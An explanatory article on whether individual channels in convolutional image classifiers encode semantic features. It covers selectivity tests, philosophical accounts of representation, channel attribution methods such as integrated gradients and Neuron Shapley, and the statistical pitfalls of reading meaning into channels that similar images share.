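# Evidence that individual neurons or channels in convolutional networks encode semantic features

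## What it means for a channel to encode a semantic feature

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that processes images through a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The most common kind, the classifier, outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Its convolutional layers consist of channels, and each channel measures how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have held that single channels in the deeper layers represent things people have words for, such as beds, wheels or airplanes. Others think the evidence for this is poor. They disagree partly about experiments and partly about what it means to say that a channel encodes beds.

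### How a convolutional classifier works

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a two-by-two filter might have −1 in both left cells and +1 in both right cells. The sum is 6 over a patch that is dark on the left (pixel values of 0) and bright on the right (values of 3), and 0 over an evenly bright patch. So this filter measures vertical edges with the darker side on the left. The network slides the same filter across the whole image, which gives one sum per position, and replaces every negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The resulting grid is an activation map, and the filter together with its map is a channel.

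Filters in the next layer do the same to the first layer's maps. Each one covers a patch of all those maps at once, so it can respond to an arrangement of edges, and filters in later layers can respond to combinations of those arrangements. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which discards exact position.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe the layout of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that many later studies analysed. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Its fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 × 13 values, which pooling reduces to 6 × 6. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, and the values no longer form a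 map. The last layer produces one number per category, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 5 for "bedroom", 3 for "hotel room" and 0 for "beach" become probabilities of 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 per cent.

What a channel responds to is a by-product of training. The process starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for a million or more images, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody chooses what the channels will measure, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

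### Neurons, channels, directions and bases

In a layer with only three channels, the activations at one position in a photograph of a bed might form the list, or vector, (2, 0, 1). The 2 is the activation of one neuron, meaning one channel at one position. The channel is the whole map that contains the 2. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) also uses "neuron" for a whole filter. "Unit" is the neutral word for whichever single component a study examines.

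A direction assigns a weight to each channel, and its reading is the weighted sum of the channel values. For the vector (2, 0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Reading the first channel alone is also a direction, (1, 0, 0). The three single-channel directions form a basis because their readings together determine the vector. Infinitely many other sets of directions do too. For example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0) give readings of 2, −1 and 0, from which (2, 0, 1) can be recovered. Since both bases carry the same information, it takes a further argument to show that the channels are the right things to inspect.

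### Where the question comes from

The habit of asking what a single unit responds to comes from neuroscience. From the 1950s onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex and found that many respond to edges. *A Lesson from a Vision Scientist* (2009) points out that they did not know what this edge sensitivity was for. Later recordings found cells higher in the visual system with far more selective responses, and neuroscientists still argue over "grandmother cells", hypothetical cells that respond only to one familiar object or person. Artificial networks made it easier to study what single units respond to, because a researcher can record every unit's response to every image.

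In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) posed the question for image classifiers in the form researchers still use. They trained a network with AlexNet's layout to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, without labelling any objects. When they cut bedroom photographs down to the minimum that the network still classified as bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases. They also asked people to name what the images that most activated a unit had in common, and for many units in the last pooling layer, the answer was an object. They called these units object detectors, a term still in use. In 2017, a method called Network Dissection made the search for such units a routine measurement by comparing activation maps with labelled regions of images.

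### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a channel in a scene classifier are nearly all of bedrooms, and the channel's activations are highest over the bed. A researcher who writes that the channel encodes beds could mean any of five things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The weakest claim is that *the channel responds more, on average, to beds than to other things*. One common index, which Gale and colleagues also computed, takes the mean activation over images with the object, subtracts the mean over all other images, and divides the difference by the sum of the two means. If beds average 6 and everything else averages 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Equal averages over a fair sample of images would refute the claim. The claim can be true even if the channel doesn't respond to most beds, because an average of 6 can come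 from one bed in ten at 60 and the other nine at zero.

A channel is a bed detector in the ordinary sense only if it responds to nearly all beds and to little else. To test this claim, the researcher picks an activation threshold and counts individual images to find the hit rate (the share of bed images above the threshold) and the false alarm rate (the share of bedless images above it). If no threshold gives a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate, the claim is false. The images that activate a channel most strongly cannot test this claim on their own, because they leave out most of the data. Gale and colleagues describe a unit in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating images showed monarch butterflies, but the data contained 1,241 monarch images, and the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than those 60.

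The problem is worse for rare objects. Suppose 100 photographs in 10,000 contain a bed, and the channel exceeds its threshold on 90 of those and on 5% of the rest. Both rates look good, but 5% of 9,900 is 495, so more than five in six of the photographs that activate the channel contain no bed. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how well a unit must perform to be called a detector is a question of terminology. One moderate standard they mention requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, and this hypothetical channel meets only the first requirement.

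Even a channel with excellent rates might be responding to a colour, texture or background that often appears with beds. Whether it responds to beds themselves depends on what it does when beds and these other features appear separately. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with apples in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. To distinguish them, researchers must vary colour and ripeness independently. For the bed channel, the confounding feature might be white linen, so researchers need images of beds without linen and of linen without beds, such as sheets on a washing line.

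Pohl and colleagues put the test as a formula. Let s be whether a bed is present, r the channel's activation and n whether there is linen. Their "conditional sensitivity" is

I(s; r | n) / H(s | n),

where H(s | n) is the uncertainty about the bed that remains once one knows about the linen, and I(s; r | n) is the part of that uncertainty which the activation removes. A channel that tracks only linen scores zero, and the claim is refuted. The weakness of the test is that it covers only the rivals somebody thought of. A rival may not even have a name, since, as Zhou and colleagues remark, the parts of an object that matter for recognising it need not be the parts for which people have words.

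All of this concerns what activates the channel. Observing its responses cannot show whether later layers use its signal as information about beds. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the channel to zero and measuring what changes. If the logits for "bedroom" and "hotel room" stay the same, that counts heavily against such use, though another channel carrying the same signal could be compensating. If ablation degrades every logit equally, the network was using the channel, but not as information about beds in particular. A channel that responds to linen may also help the classifier by reliably raising the bedroom logit, even though it does not respond to beds as such.

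Last comes the claim that *the single channel is the right place to look*, as opposed to some combination of channels. A direction that separates beds from other things clearly better than any one channel does would refute it. The toy layer shows how that can happen, with the second channel left out because it is zero throughout:

| Image | First channel | Third channel | Direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
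|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Another bed | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Airplane | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bathtub | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

Both beds score above 1.8 along the direction, and everything else scores below. No threshold on either channel alone separates them this way, although each channel responds more to beds on average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) calls a unit polysemantic if it responds to several concepts, as the first channel does to beds and airplanes. Conversely, one object can be spread over many channels. Zhou and colleagues counted six units for lamps, each selective for a different type of lamp.

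There is still some reason to expect single channels to encode semantic features, because ReLU acts on each channel separately and lets only positive values through. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle argue in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that this makes the directions of individual units critical to how such networks pass information on. This is a good reason to look at channels first, but it does not guarantee that training will align any of them with a concept such as beds. The next layer takes weighted sums of channels, so it can use a combination as easily as a single channel.

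### Whether a selective response is a representation

Philosophers were debating a version of this problem before anyone analyzed the internal units of a classifier. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes what William Ramsey calls the "receptor notion", on which an internal state represents a state of affairs if that state of affairs regularly and reliably causes it. On this view, cortical cells that reliably respond to edges represent edges, and a channel that responds reliably enough to beds represents beds. Ramsey objects in his chapter *The receptor notion and its problems* (2009) that this counts far too many things as representations. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, so the pin would represent the trigger, and smoke would likewise represent fire. Ramsey considers this absurd and concludes that reliable causation is not enough for representation.

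On the usual view, which Ward (2026) states directly, a physical state is a representation only because of the job it does in the system around it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, applies this idea to neural networks and sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben finds the existing evidence for single units weak on both conditions.

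The critics must mean more by "role" than having an effect, though, since the firing pin has the effect of firing the cartridge. The effect has to depend on the information. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends simple sensory states as representations on this ground, arguing that one can intervene on the information a state conveys without disturbing its causal role. In a network, one might replace the bed channel's map with its map from a different photograph. The channel would still send ordinary values to later layers, but those values would no longer depend on the scene in front of the camera.

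A separate argument for requiring use is that it lets us say when a channel's response is an error. Suppose the bed channel responds to a sofa with cushions. If the channel represents whatever reliably activates it, then it represents beds-or-sofas, and the response is not a mistake. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make this point with a face area in the human brain that responds to electric outlets that look like faces. The response to an outlet counts as misrepresentation only once a researcher brings in a task, such as identifying other people. Researchers disagree about how much weight error should carry. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a representation to satisfy criteria of information, use and misrepresentation, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) has close counterparts of the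 first two and rejects the last.

Others reply that a selective response is worth knowing about whatever one calls it. Views that count detectors as genuine representations are called "liberal", and Artiga (2026) reports in *Understanding Structural Representations* that many philosophers reject them. Baker and colleagues distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in actual use, and say that the stricter notions serve different purposes and are no more correct. Finding usable information about beds in a layer gives a possible explanation of how the network recognises bedrooms, so the researcher knows where to intervene. The information can also be useful without explaining how the network works. For example, Zhou and colleagues used their units to locate objects in a photograph during the same pass that classified the scene, which requires good hit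 and false alarm rates but does not depend on what the classifier does with the signal.

This seems right, on one condition that the philosopher Rosa Cao stated in a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025). Cao said that scientists may go on using "representation" in the loose sense, and that the only bad part is switching between the two senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't". A researcher makes this mistake by measuring only a channel's responses and then writing that the network uses its bed channel to recognise bedrooms.

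## How channel attribution works and what its scores show

A channel can respond strongly to a photograph and still have no effect on the network's output. To find the channels that affect it, researchers compute channel attributions, which score how much each channel in a layer raised or lowered one output, usually a logit, on one image. Most attribution methods score a whole layer at once, while ablation takes a separate run of the network for every channel.

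### Activation times gradient

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used a simple version on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They estimated a neuron's effect on a logit as its activation times its gradient, which is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation rises. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.005, the gradient is 0.5. A channel's score is the sum of these products over all positions p in its map:

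score of channel k = Σₚ aₖ(p) × ∂y/∂aₖ(p),

where aₖ(p) is the activation at position p and y is the logit. Suppose a layer has three channels whose maps have only two positions, the left and right halves of a bedroom photograph:

| Channel | Activations (left, right) | Gradients of the bedroom logit | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2, −2 | 0 |
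| C | 2, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 | −1 |

B is the most active channel but scores zero. C is also active, but it lowers the bedroom logit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object to measuring importance by activation because activations are never negative after ReLU, so they cannot distinguish a channel that supports an answer from one that opposes it.

The product is a linear approximation because it assumes that the gradient would stay the same as the activation dropped to zero. Olah and colleagues consider this safe between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. For longer distances, *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compared the sum of all the scores in a layer with the logit, for 20 random logits and every image in ImageNet's validation set. In several networks, the correlation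 was close to perfect for most hidden layers and much worse for pixels. This supports the layer totals more than the individual scores, since errors in different channels' scores could cancel out in the total.

### A layer where the scores are exact

Many classifiers replace each map in the last convolutional layer with its mean and compute every logit as a weighted sum of those means:

logit for class c = b꜀ + Σₖ wₖ꜀ × mₖ.

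Here mₖ is the mean activation of channel k, wₖ꜀ is its weight for class c, and b꜀ is a constant called the bias. The logit is a linear function of the channel means, so channel k contributes exactly wₖ꜀ × mₖ, and setting it to zero changes the logit by that amount. With N positions, the gradient at each one is wₖ꜀ / N, so multiplying each activation by its gradient and summing over positions gives the same score.

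If A, B and C sat in such a layer, with no bias, their contributions to two logits might be:

| Channel | Mean activation | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution | Weight for "hotel room" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Logit | | | 3 | | 1 |

A has the highest score for "bedroom", but it contributes just as much to "hotel room", so it doesn't explain why one logit is higher than the other. The whole difference of 2 between the logits comes from C, even though C's score for "bedroom" is negative. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a channel that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on them. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje therefore subtract a neuron's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class in *Computationally Efficient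 Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018). A researcher can also attribute the difference between two logits directly. In either case, a claim that a channel was important is incomplete without the output it was important for.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used the same arithmetic to make heatmaps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They multiplied each channel's map by its class weight and added the maps together, so that each position showed its share of the logit. (Their formula uses sums where the one above uses means, and it sets the bias to zero.) For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" heatmap highlighted the round upper part and the "palace" heatmap highlighted the flat lower part. Both heatmaps used the same activations and differed only in their class weights.

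### Saturation and integrated gradients

In earlier layers, the approximation can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If later layers apply this function to a channel whose activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so the channel's score is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet setting the channel to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. This failure is called saturation. The score can also be far too high. If the output is ReLU(x − 1) and the activation is 1.1, setting the channel to zero would lower the output by only 0.1, but the score is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1.

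Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over a path instead of taking it at the end. The path starts from a baseline, an input meant to represent the absence of information. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the correct effect. Applied to a hidden layer with activations h and baseline activations h′, the score of neuron j is

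(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(h′ + α(h − h′)) / ∂hⱼ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. A channel's score is again the sum over its positions.

The method's main attraction is completeness, meaning that the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Users can also use completeness to check the computation, which approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to confirm that the total is close.

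Completeness fixes the sum of the channels' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of applying integrated gradients to a hidden layer. One moves the activations in a straight line, as in the formula above. The other fades the photograph in from a baseline image, and the activations follow whatever curve the network produces. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation at each step by the gradient at that step, then adds up the products.

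The two paths can give completely different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, P and Q, which start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Along a straight line P is always the smaller, so P gets a score of 1 and Q gets 0. But if fading in the photograph brings P to 1 before Q starts to rise, the output stays at 0 until Q rises, so Q gets a score of 1 and P gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line was the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such a proof can justify choosing the straight line only to someone who already wants the scores to satisfy those axioms.

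### The choice of baseline

Even in the last layer, where attribution is exact, a score depends on the baseline the researcher compares the image with. Channel A has a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so its contribution relative to zero is 3. If a black image gives the channel a mean activation of 1.5, the contribution relative to black is (2 − 1.5) × 1.5 = 0.75. If a white image gives it 2.5, the contribution relative to white is −0.75. All three figures are correct, but A supports "bedroom" relative to zero or black and opposes it relative to white. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists a layer's activations for black, white, noise and average images among the possible baselines, and mostly uses white.

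Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition because a black image signifies the absence of objects. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so the pixels of a black camera can never receive credit, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a more serious case, in which a black baseline gives almost no importance to dark skin lesions, although darkness is strongly associated with melanoma. A channel in a hidden layer can also receive no credit if it responds equally to the photograph and the baseline.

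The choice of baseline also has a large effect in ordinary use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines for integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images. The quality score, where higher is better, was 0.156 for a black image, 0.272 for an image of the average colour and 0.304 for a blurred copy of the photograph. These scores are for pixel attributions, and attributions to channels in a deep layer may be less sensitive to the baseline. Still, Sarpong and Commey (2026) rightly conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such choices, and that studies should report them.

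### Conductance and Neuron Shapley

Dhamdhere and colleagues reached the version of the method that fades in the image by another route. They began with the integrated gradients of the pixels and asked how much of that credit flows through a given hidden unit, a quantity they call conductance. For a hidden unit y, an image x with pixels xᵢ and a baseline image x′, it is

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

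where F is the output and α marks the progress from baseline to image. Shrikumar and colleagues showed, by applying the chain rule, that this equals the sum of gradient times change in activation along the path.

To test conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 ImageNet images and removed them one at a time. The correlation between a filter's score and the resulting drop in the logit was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for raw activations and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They regard the 0.92 as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. In a separate test, they chose five filters by each method and trained a simple classifier on them to sort images into five classes. Averaged over four such tasks, the classifier was right 69% of the time with filters chosen by conductance and 47% with filters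 chosen by activation. High-scoring filters therefore carry a good deal of information about the class.

But a channel's score may not match the effect of removing that channel. In the straight-line example with P and Q, Q scores 0, yet setting Q to 0 removes the whole output, because the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the effect of resetting them all to their baseline values, but the scores of a subset may not add up to the effect of resetting only that subset.

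*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scores filters by removing them, using a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among the members of a team. A filter's score is the average improvement when it is added to the network, taken over every possible order of adding the filters one by one. By this rule, P and Q get 0.5 each, since whichever of the two is added later raises the output from 0 to 1. An absent filter outputs its average value for a set of images instead of zero. The score usually measures a contribution to accuracy over many images, so it does not explain a single prediction.

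Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters, too many to compute every order, so Ghorbani and Zou used a sample of orders. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Reducing accuracy to chance took twice as many filters when they were chosen by conductance rather than by Neuron Shapley. This comparison somewhat favours Neuron Shapley, because its scores come from the same kind of removal as the test.

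### Contributions that cancel

Channel B in the first example scored zero because its activity in the left half of the photograph added 2 to the bedroom logit and its activity in the right half subtracted 2. A channel with no effect anywhere would get the same score. Olah and colleagues warn that summing over positions loses a lot of information and can miss important parts of the explanation, but scoring each neuron separately would produce tens of thousands of scores.

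Hamblin and colleagues keep positive and negative attributions separate. They studied a unit in InceptionV1 that other researchers had described as a curve detector, and attributed its activation to the previous layer. Some images produced both large positive and large negative attributions. In some of these images, a curve in one place excited the unit while a curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, the positive and negative attributions came from different channels at the same position, so adding them together hid both.

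Hamblin and colleagues point out that an image could also produce large positive and negative attributions without containing anything relevant to the unit. A layer may store more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. An unrelated feature then partly excites the unit, and negative weights cancel the excitation. The large scores would come from this interference between features, which could mislead a researcher trying to interpret those channels.

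### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues use a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition) to look for groups of channels that contribute together. They applied it to ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, and all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they used integrated gradients to attribute the highest logit to the neurons of a hidden layer, then added up the scores within each channel. They used 10 points along the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest.

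Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total, and they became sparser with depth. Sparsity was measured with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero value. For four channels with values 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is about 0.74. Some of the difference between contributions and activations is expected, because a contribution is small whenever either the activation or the gradient is small. But the result still suggests that most of the channels active on an image contribute little to the winning logit.

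The researchers then summed each channel's positive and negative contributions over positions separately. In early layers, channels that contributed strongly in one direction also tended to contribute strongly in the other. This relationship weakened with depth, so cancellation is a particular concern in early layers.

To find groups of channels, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent its input using a few items from a large dictionary. The input was an image's list of channel contributions, and each item, which they call a mode, was a weighted group of channels. The dictionary had three times as many modes as the layer had channels, and the modes explained about 85% of the variance in the contributions on average. For this step, the researchers kept only the channels whose summed contribution was positive, so the modes describe only what raised the winning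 logit.

Melander and colleagues measured how well each mode tracked a class by correlating its strength on every image with whether the image belonged to the class. Modes tracked classes better than single channels did. Modes built from contributions also did better than modes built from activations, especially in intermediate layers. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder never saw the class labels, but the contributions themselves contain class information because they are calculated for each image's predicted class. In an average-pooling layer, for example, they are the mean activations multiplied by that class's weights. This class information probably explains part of the advantage over activations, but it does not affect the comparison between modes and single channels when both use contributions.

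The study counts a mode as related to a class if their correlation exceeds 0.2, but a mode can reach about that level while responding mostly to other classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a mode that activated for all 50 images of pandas and for 1,200 other images would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the panda class. Such a mode would be useful for finding pandas, even though 96% of the images that activated it would show something else.

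Melander and colleagues followed the correlations with two interventions. For each class, they found the most closely related mode and removed either its most heavily weighted channels (ablation) or all the other channels (preservation). They compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on a random other class. For the black widow spider, they used the two most closely related modes. Removing 2% of the layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, removing channels chosen from contribution modes reduced accuracy more selectively than removing channels chosen from activation modes. The method also worked for a broader category, since removing the channels in dog-related modes from late layers eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs.

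In the preservation test, the network kept its accuracy on the chosen class and lost it on others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy on one class's images does not reflect false alarms. A damaged network that labeled every photograph "black widow" would produce the same pattern. The ablation result does not have this problem, because the network still recognized the other classes.

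In a vision transformer, which does not use convolutional channels in this way, activation modes correlated with classes better than contribution modes did for two of the three kinds of layer tested. But in the later half of the network, removing the top components of activation modes from one of these two kinds of layer harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of the class in question. A unit's response can therefore correlate well with a class without showing what the network needs to recognise that class.

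### What a high score establishes

A high score means that the channel's signal raised this output on this image, relative to this baseline and within the accuracy of the method. Melander and colleagues call contributions a "direct causal measure", whereas Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Their worry applies mainly to input features, which may be correlated for unknown reasons outside the network. Inside a network, a researcher can change one activation and leave the others in the layer alone, so the gradient is the effect of a small intervention. But the example of P and Q shows that a sum of such effects along a path need not equal the effect of removing the channel, so a researcher has to remove the channel to show that the network needs it.

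A high score also doesn't show that the channel is the right unit to study. The toy layer in the previous section has activations (2, 0, 1). If the weights for "bedroom" are (1, 0, 2), the channels contribute 2, 0 and 2, and the logit is 4. In the other basis given there, (0.6, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0), the contributions are 4.4, −0.4 and 0. These also add up to 4, so completeness holds in both bases. The second basis makes the explanation look simpler here, because nearly all of the total contribution comes from one direction.

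Most importantly, the calculation uses activations, gradients and a baseline, but no information about what the channel responds to. A channel that responds only to linen, like the one in the previous section, can therefore score as highly for "bedroom" as a true bed detector. Among the filters critical to the class "dumbbell", for example, Ghorbani and Zou found one that responded to dumbbell-like shapes and another that responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Melander and colleagues likewise found that modes closely related to violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands. Some important channels do not seem to respond to objects at all. In photographs with different labels, Dhamdhere and colleagues found one filter that had high conductance because of glare and another because of red regions.

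## Whether similar images sharing important channels is evidence of meaning

An attribution score doesn't show what a channel responds to, so researchers often try to find out by comparing images. Suppose the same seven channels are among the 20 highest-scoring ones for each of three bedroom photographs. A high score on one photograph could be due to anything in it, but a channel that scores high on all three is probably responding to something they share, most obviously a bed. If other channels score highest on photographs of beaches, it seems natural to conclude that the seven channels encode beds.

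*DRNet* (2019) finds that the digit classes 2 and 5 have similar sets of important channels, as do 6 and 9, and 7 and 9. It takes this as evidence that its importance scores capture "some semantic meanings of channels". *CHIP* (2019) compares the ten most important channels for several ImageNet classes in a network's last convolutional layer. Bullfrogs and tree frogs share important channels, but tree frogs and zebras seldom do.

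Similar images could share important channels even if none of those channels encoded anything semantic. The overlap would appear if the shared channels ranked high for nearly every image, or if the images had similar activations. It would also appear if the researcher had scored all the images for the same class, or if the channels responded to a colour or texture that the images share.

### Channels that rank high for most images

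If all 512 channels of a layer were equally likely to enter an image's top 20, two random images would share 20 × 20 / 512 ≈ 0.8 channels on average, and seven or more only about once in 400,000 pairs. Against that baseline, seven shared channels look like very strong evidence of meaning.

But some channels enter the top 20 far more often than others. If channel k does so for a share pₖ of all images, the expected overlap between two random images is

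Σₖ pₖ².

Suppose ten channels each rank in the top 20 for 80% of all images. On average they take 8 of the 20 places. The other 502 channels fill the remaining 12, so each of them appears in about 2.4% of the lists. The expected overlap between two random images is 10 × 0.8² + 502 × 0.024² ≈ 6.4 + 0.3 = 6.7. A bedroom and a beach would typically share about seven channels, so finding seven shared channels between two bedrooms is not evidence that those channels encode anything about bedrooms. Adding a third random image only reduces the expected overlap to 5.1 channels, compared with 0.03 if all channels were equally likely to rank in the top 20.

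Some channels respond to most or all images, whatever they show. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, summarised which channels of InceptionV1 were most active for each ImageNet class. They found five channels in two early layers that were highly active whatever the image or class, including one that responded to the frame of the image. These channels wrongly appeared to be important features of many classes, so the researchers excluded them and repeated the analysis. The problem also occurs in deeper layers, such as the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, where Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, in *ChannelExplorer* (2026), found one channel that responds to the border of every image and another that always responds to the bottom left corner. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) reports that the channels of a network that removes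 noise from photographs fall roughly into two groups, one that responds to a small fraction of images and one that responds to most of them. The second group seems to capture common properties such as brightness.

These findings concern activations, but a channel that is active on every image need not have a high attribution on every image, so a researcher has to measure the base rates for the score being used. This takes little extra work once the scores have been computed. For example, the table that Melander and colleagues built, with the contribution of every channel on 50,000 images, is enough to calculate each pₖ and the overlap of any number of random pairs.

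The simplest correction is to subtract the overlap of unrelated pairs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) does this for small networks without convolutional layers. It measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons active for both inputs divided by the number active for at least one. It averages this over 8,192 pairs from the same group and subtracts the average over 8,192 pairs from different groups. A neuron that is active for every input raises both averages, so it contributes little to the difference.

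A Jaccard similarity is hard to interpret without a comparison to chance. If each list contains a share η of a layer's channels and all channels are equally likely to be included, unrelated lists have a Jaccard similarity of about η / (2 − η). In one example from Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, two images have 193 channels in common out of 1,364, a similarity of 0.14. Chance would produce that similarity if each list contained a quarter of the layer's channels.

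Which channels two images share also matters. A channel with a base rate of 80% is shared by 64% of random pairs, while one with a base rate of 2% is shared by only one pair in 2,500, so one rare shared channel can be better evidence than seven common ones.

### Similar activations produce similar rankings in any basis

Two consecutive frames of a video would share far more top channels than a random pair of images, whatever the channels encode, because their activations are almost the same, and so are any scores computed from them. This reasoning would also apply to scores for something other than channels.

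Take a layer with two channels. One photograph has activations (3, 1), a similar photograph has (2.8, 1.2), and the gradient of the logit is (1, 0.5) for both. Now rotate the basis by 45 degrees, which replaces the two channels with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The readings become (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, −1.13), and the gradient becomes (1.06, −0.35). Multiplying activation by gradient gives these scores:

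| Basis | Scores for the first photograph | Scores for the second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 3, 0.5 | 2.8, 0.6 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0.4 |

The first coordinate ranks highest for both photographs before and after the rotation. If this showed that the first channel encodes what the photographs have in common, it would also show that an arbitrary mixture of the two channels does.

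A general bound explains the example. Along any direction u of length 1, the two photographs' scores differ by (Δa · u)(g · u), where Δa is the difference between their activations and g is the gradient. The size of this difference is at most the length of Δa times the length of g, which here is 0.28 × 1.12 ≈ 0.32. So in any basis of perpendicular directions, if one coordinate's score leads all the others by more than 0.64 for one photograph, that coordinate is also the top one for the other photograph. The closer the activations, the smaller the lead needed.

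Measures of how a layer groups images also stay the same when the layer's activations are rotated. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) counts how many of each image's 30 nearest neighbours in a layer share its class, and notes that the result does not change under orthogonal transformations, which include rotations. A high count therefore shows that the layer as a whole brings images of a class together, but it is not evidence about single channels.

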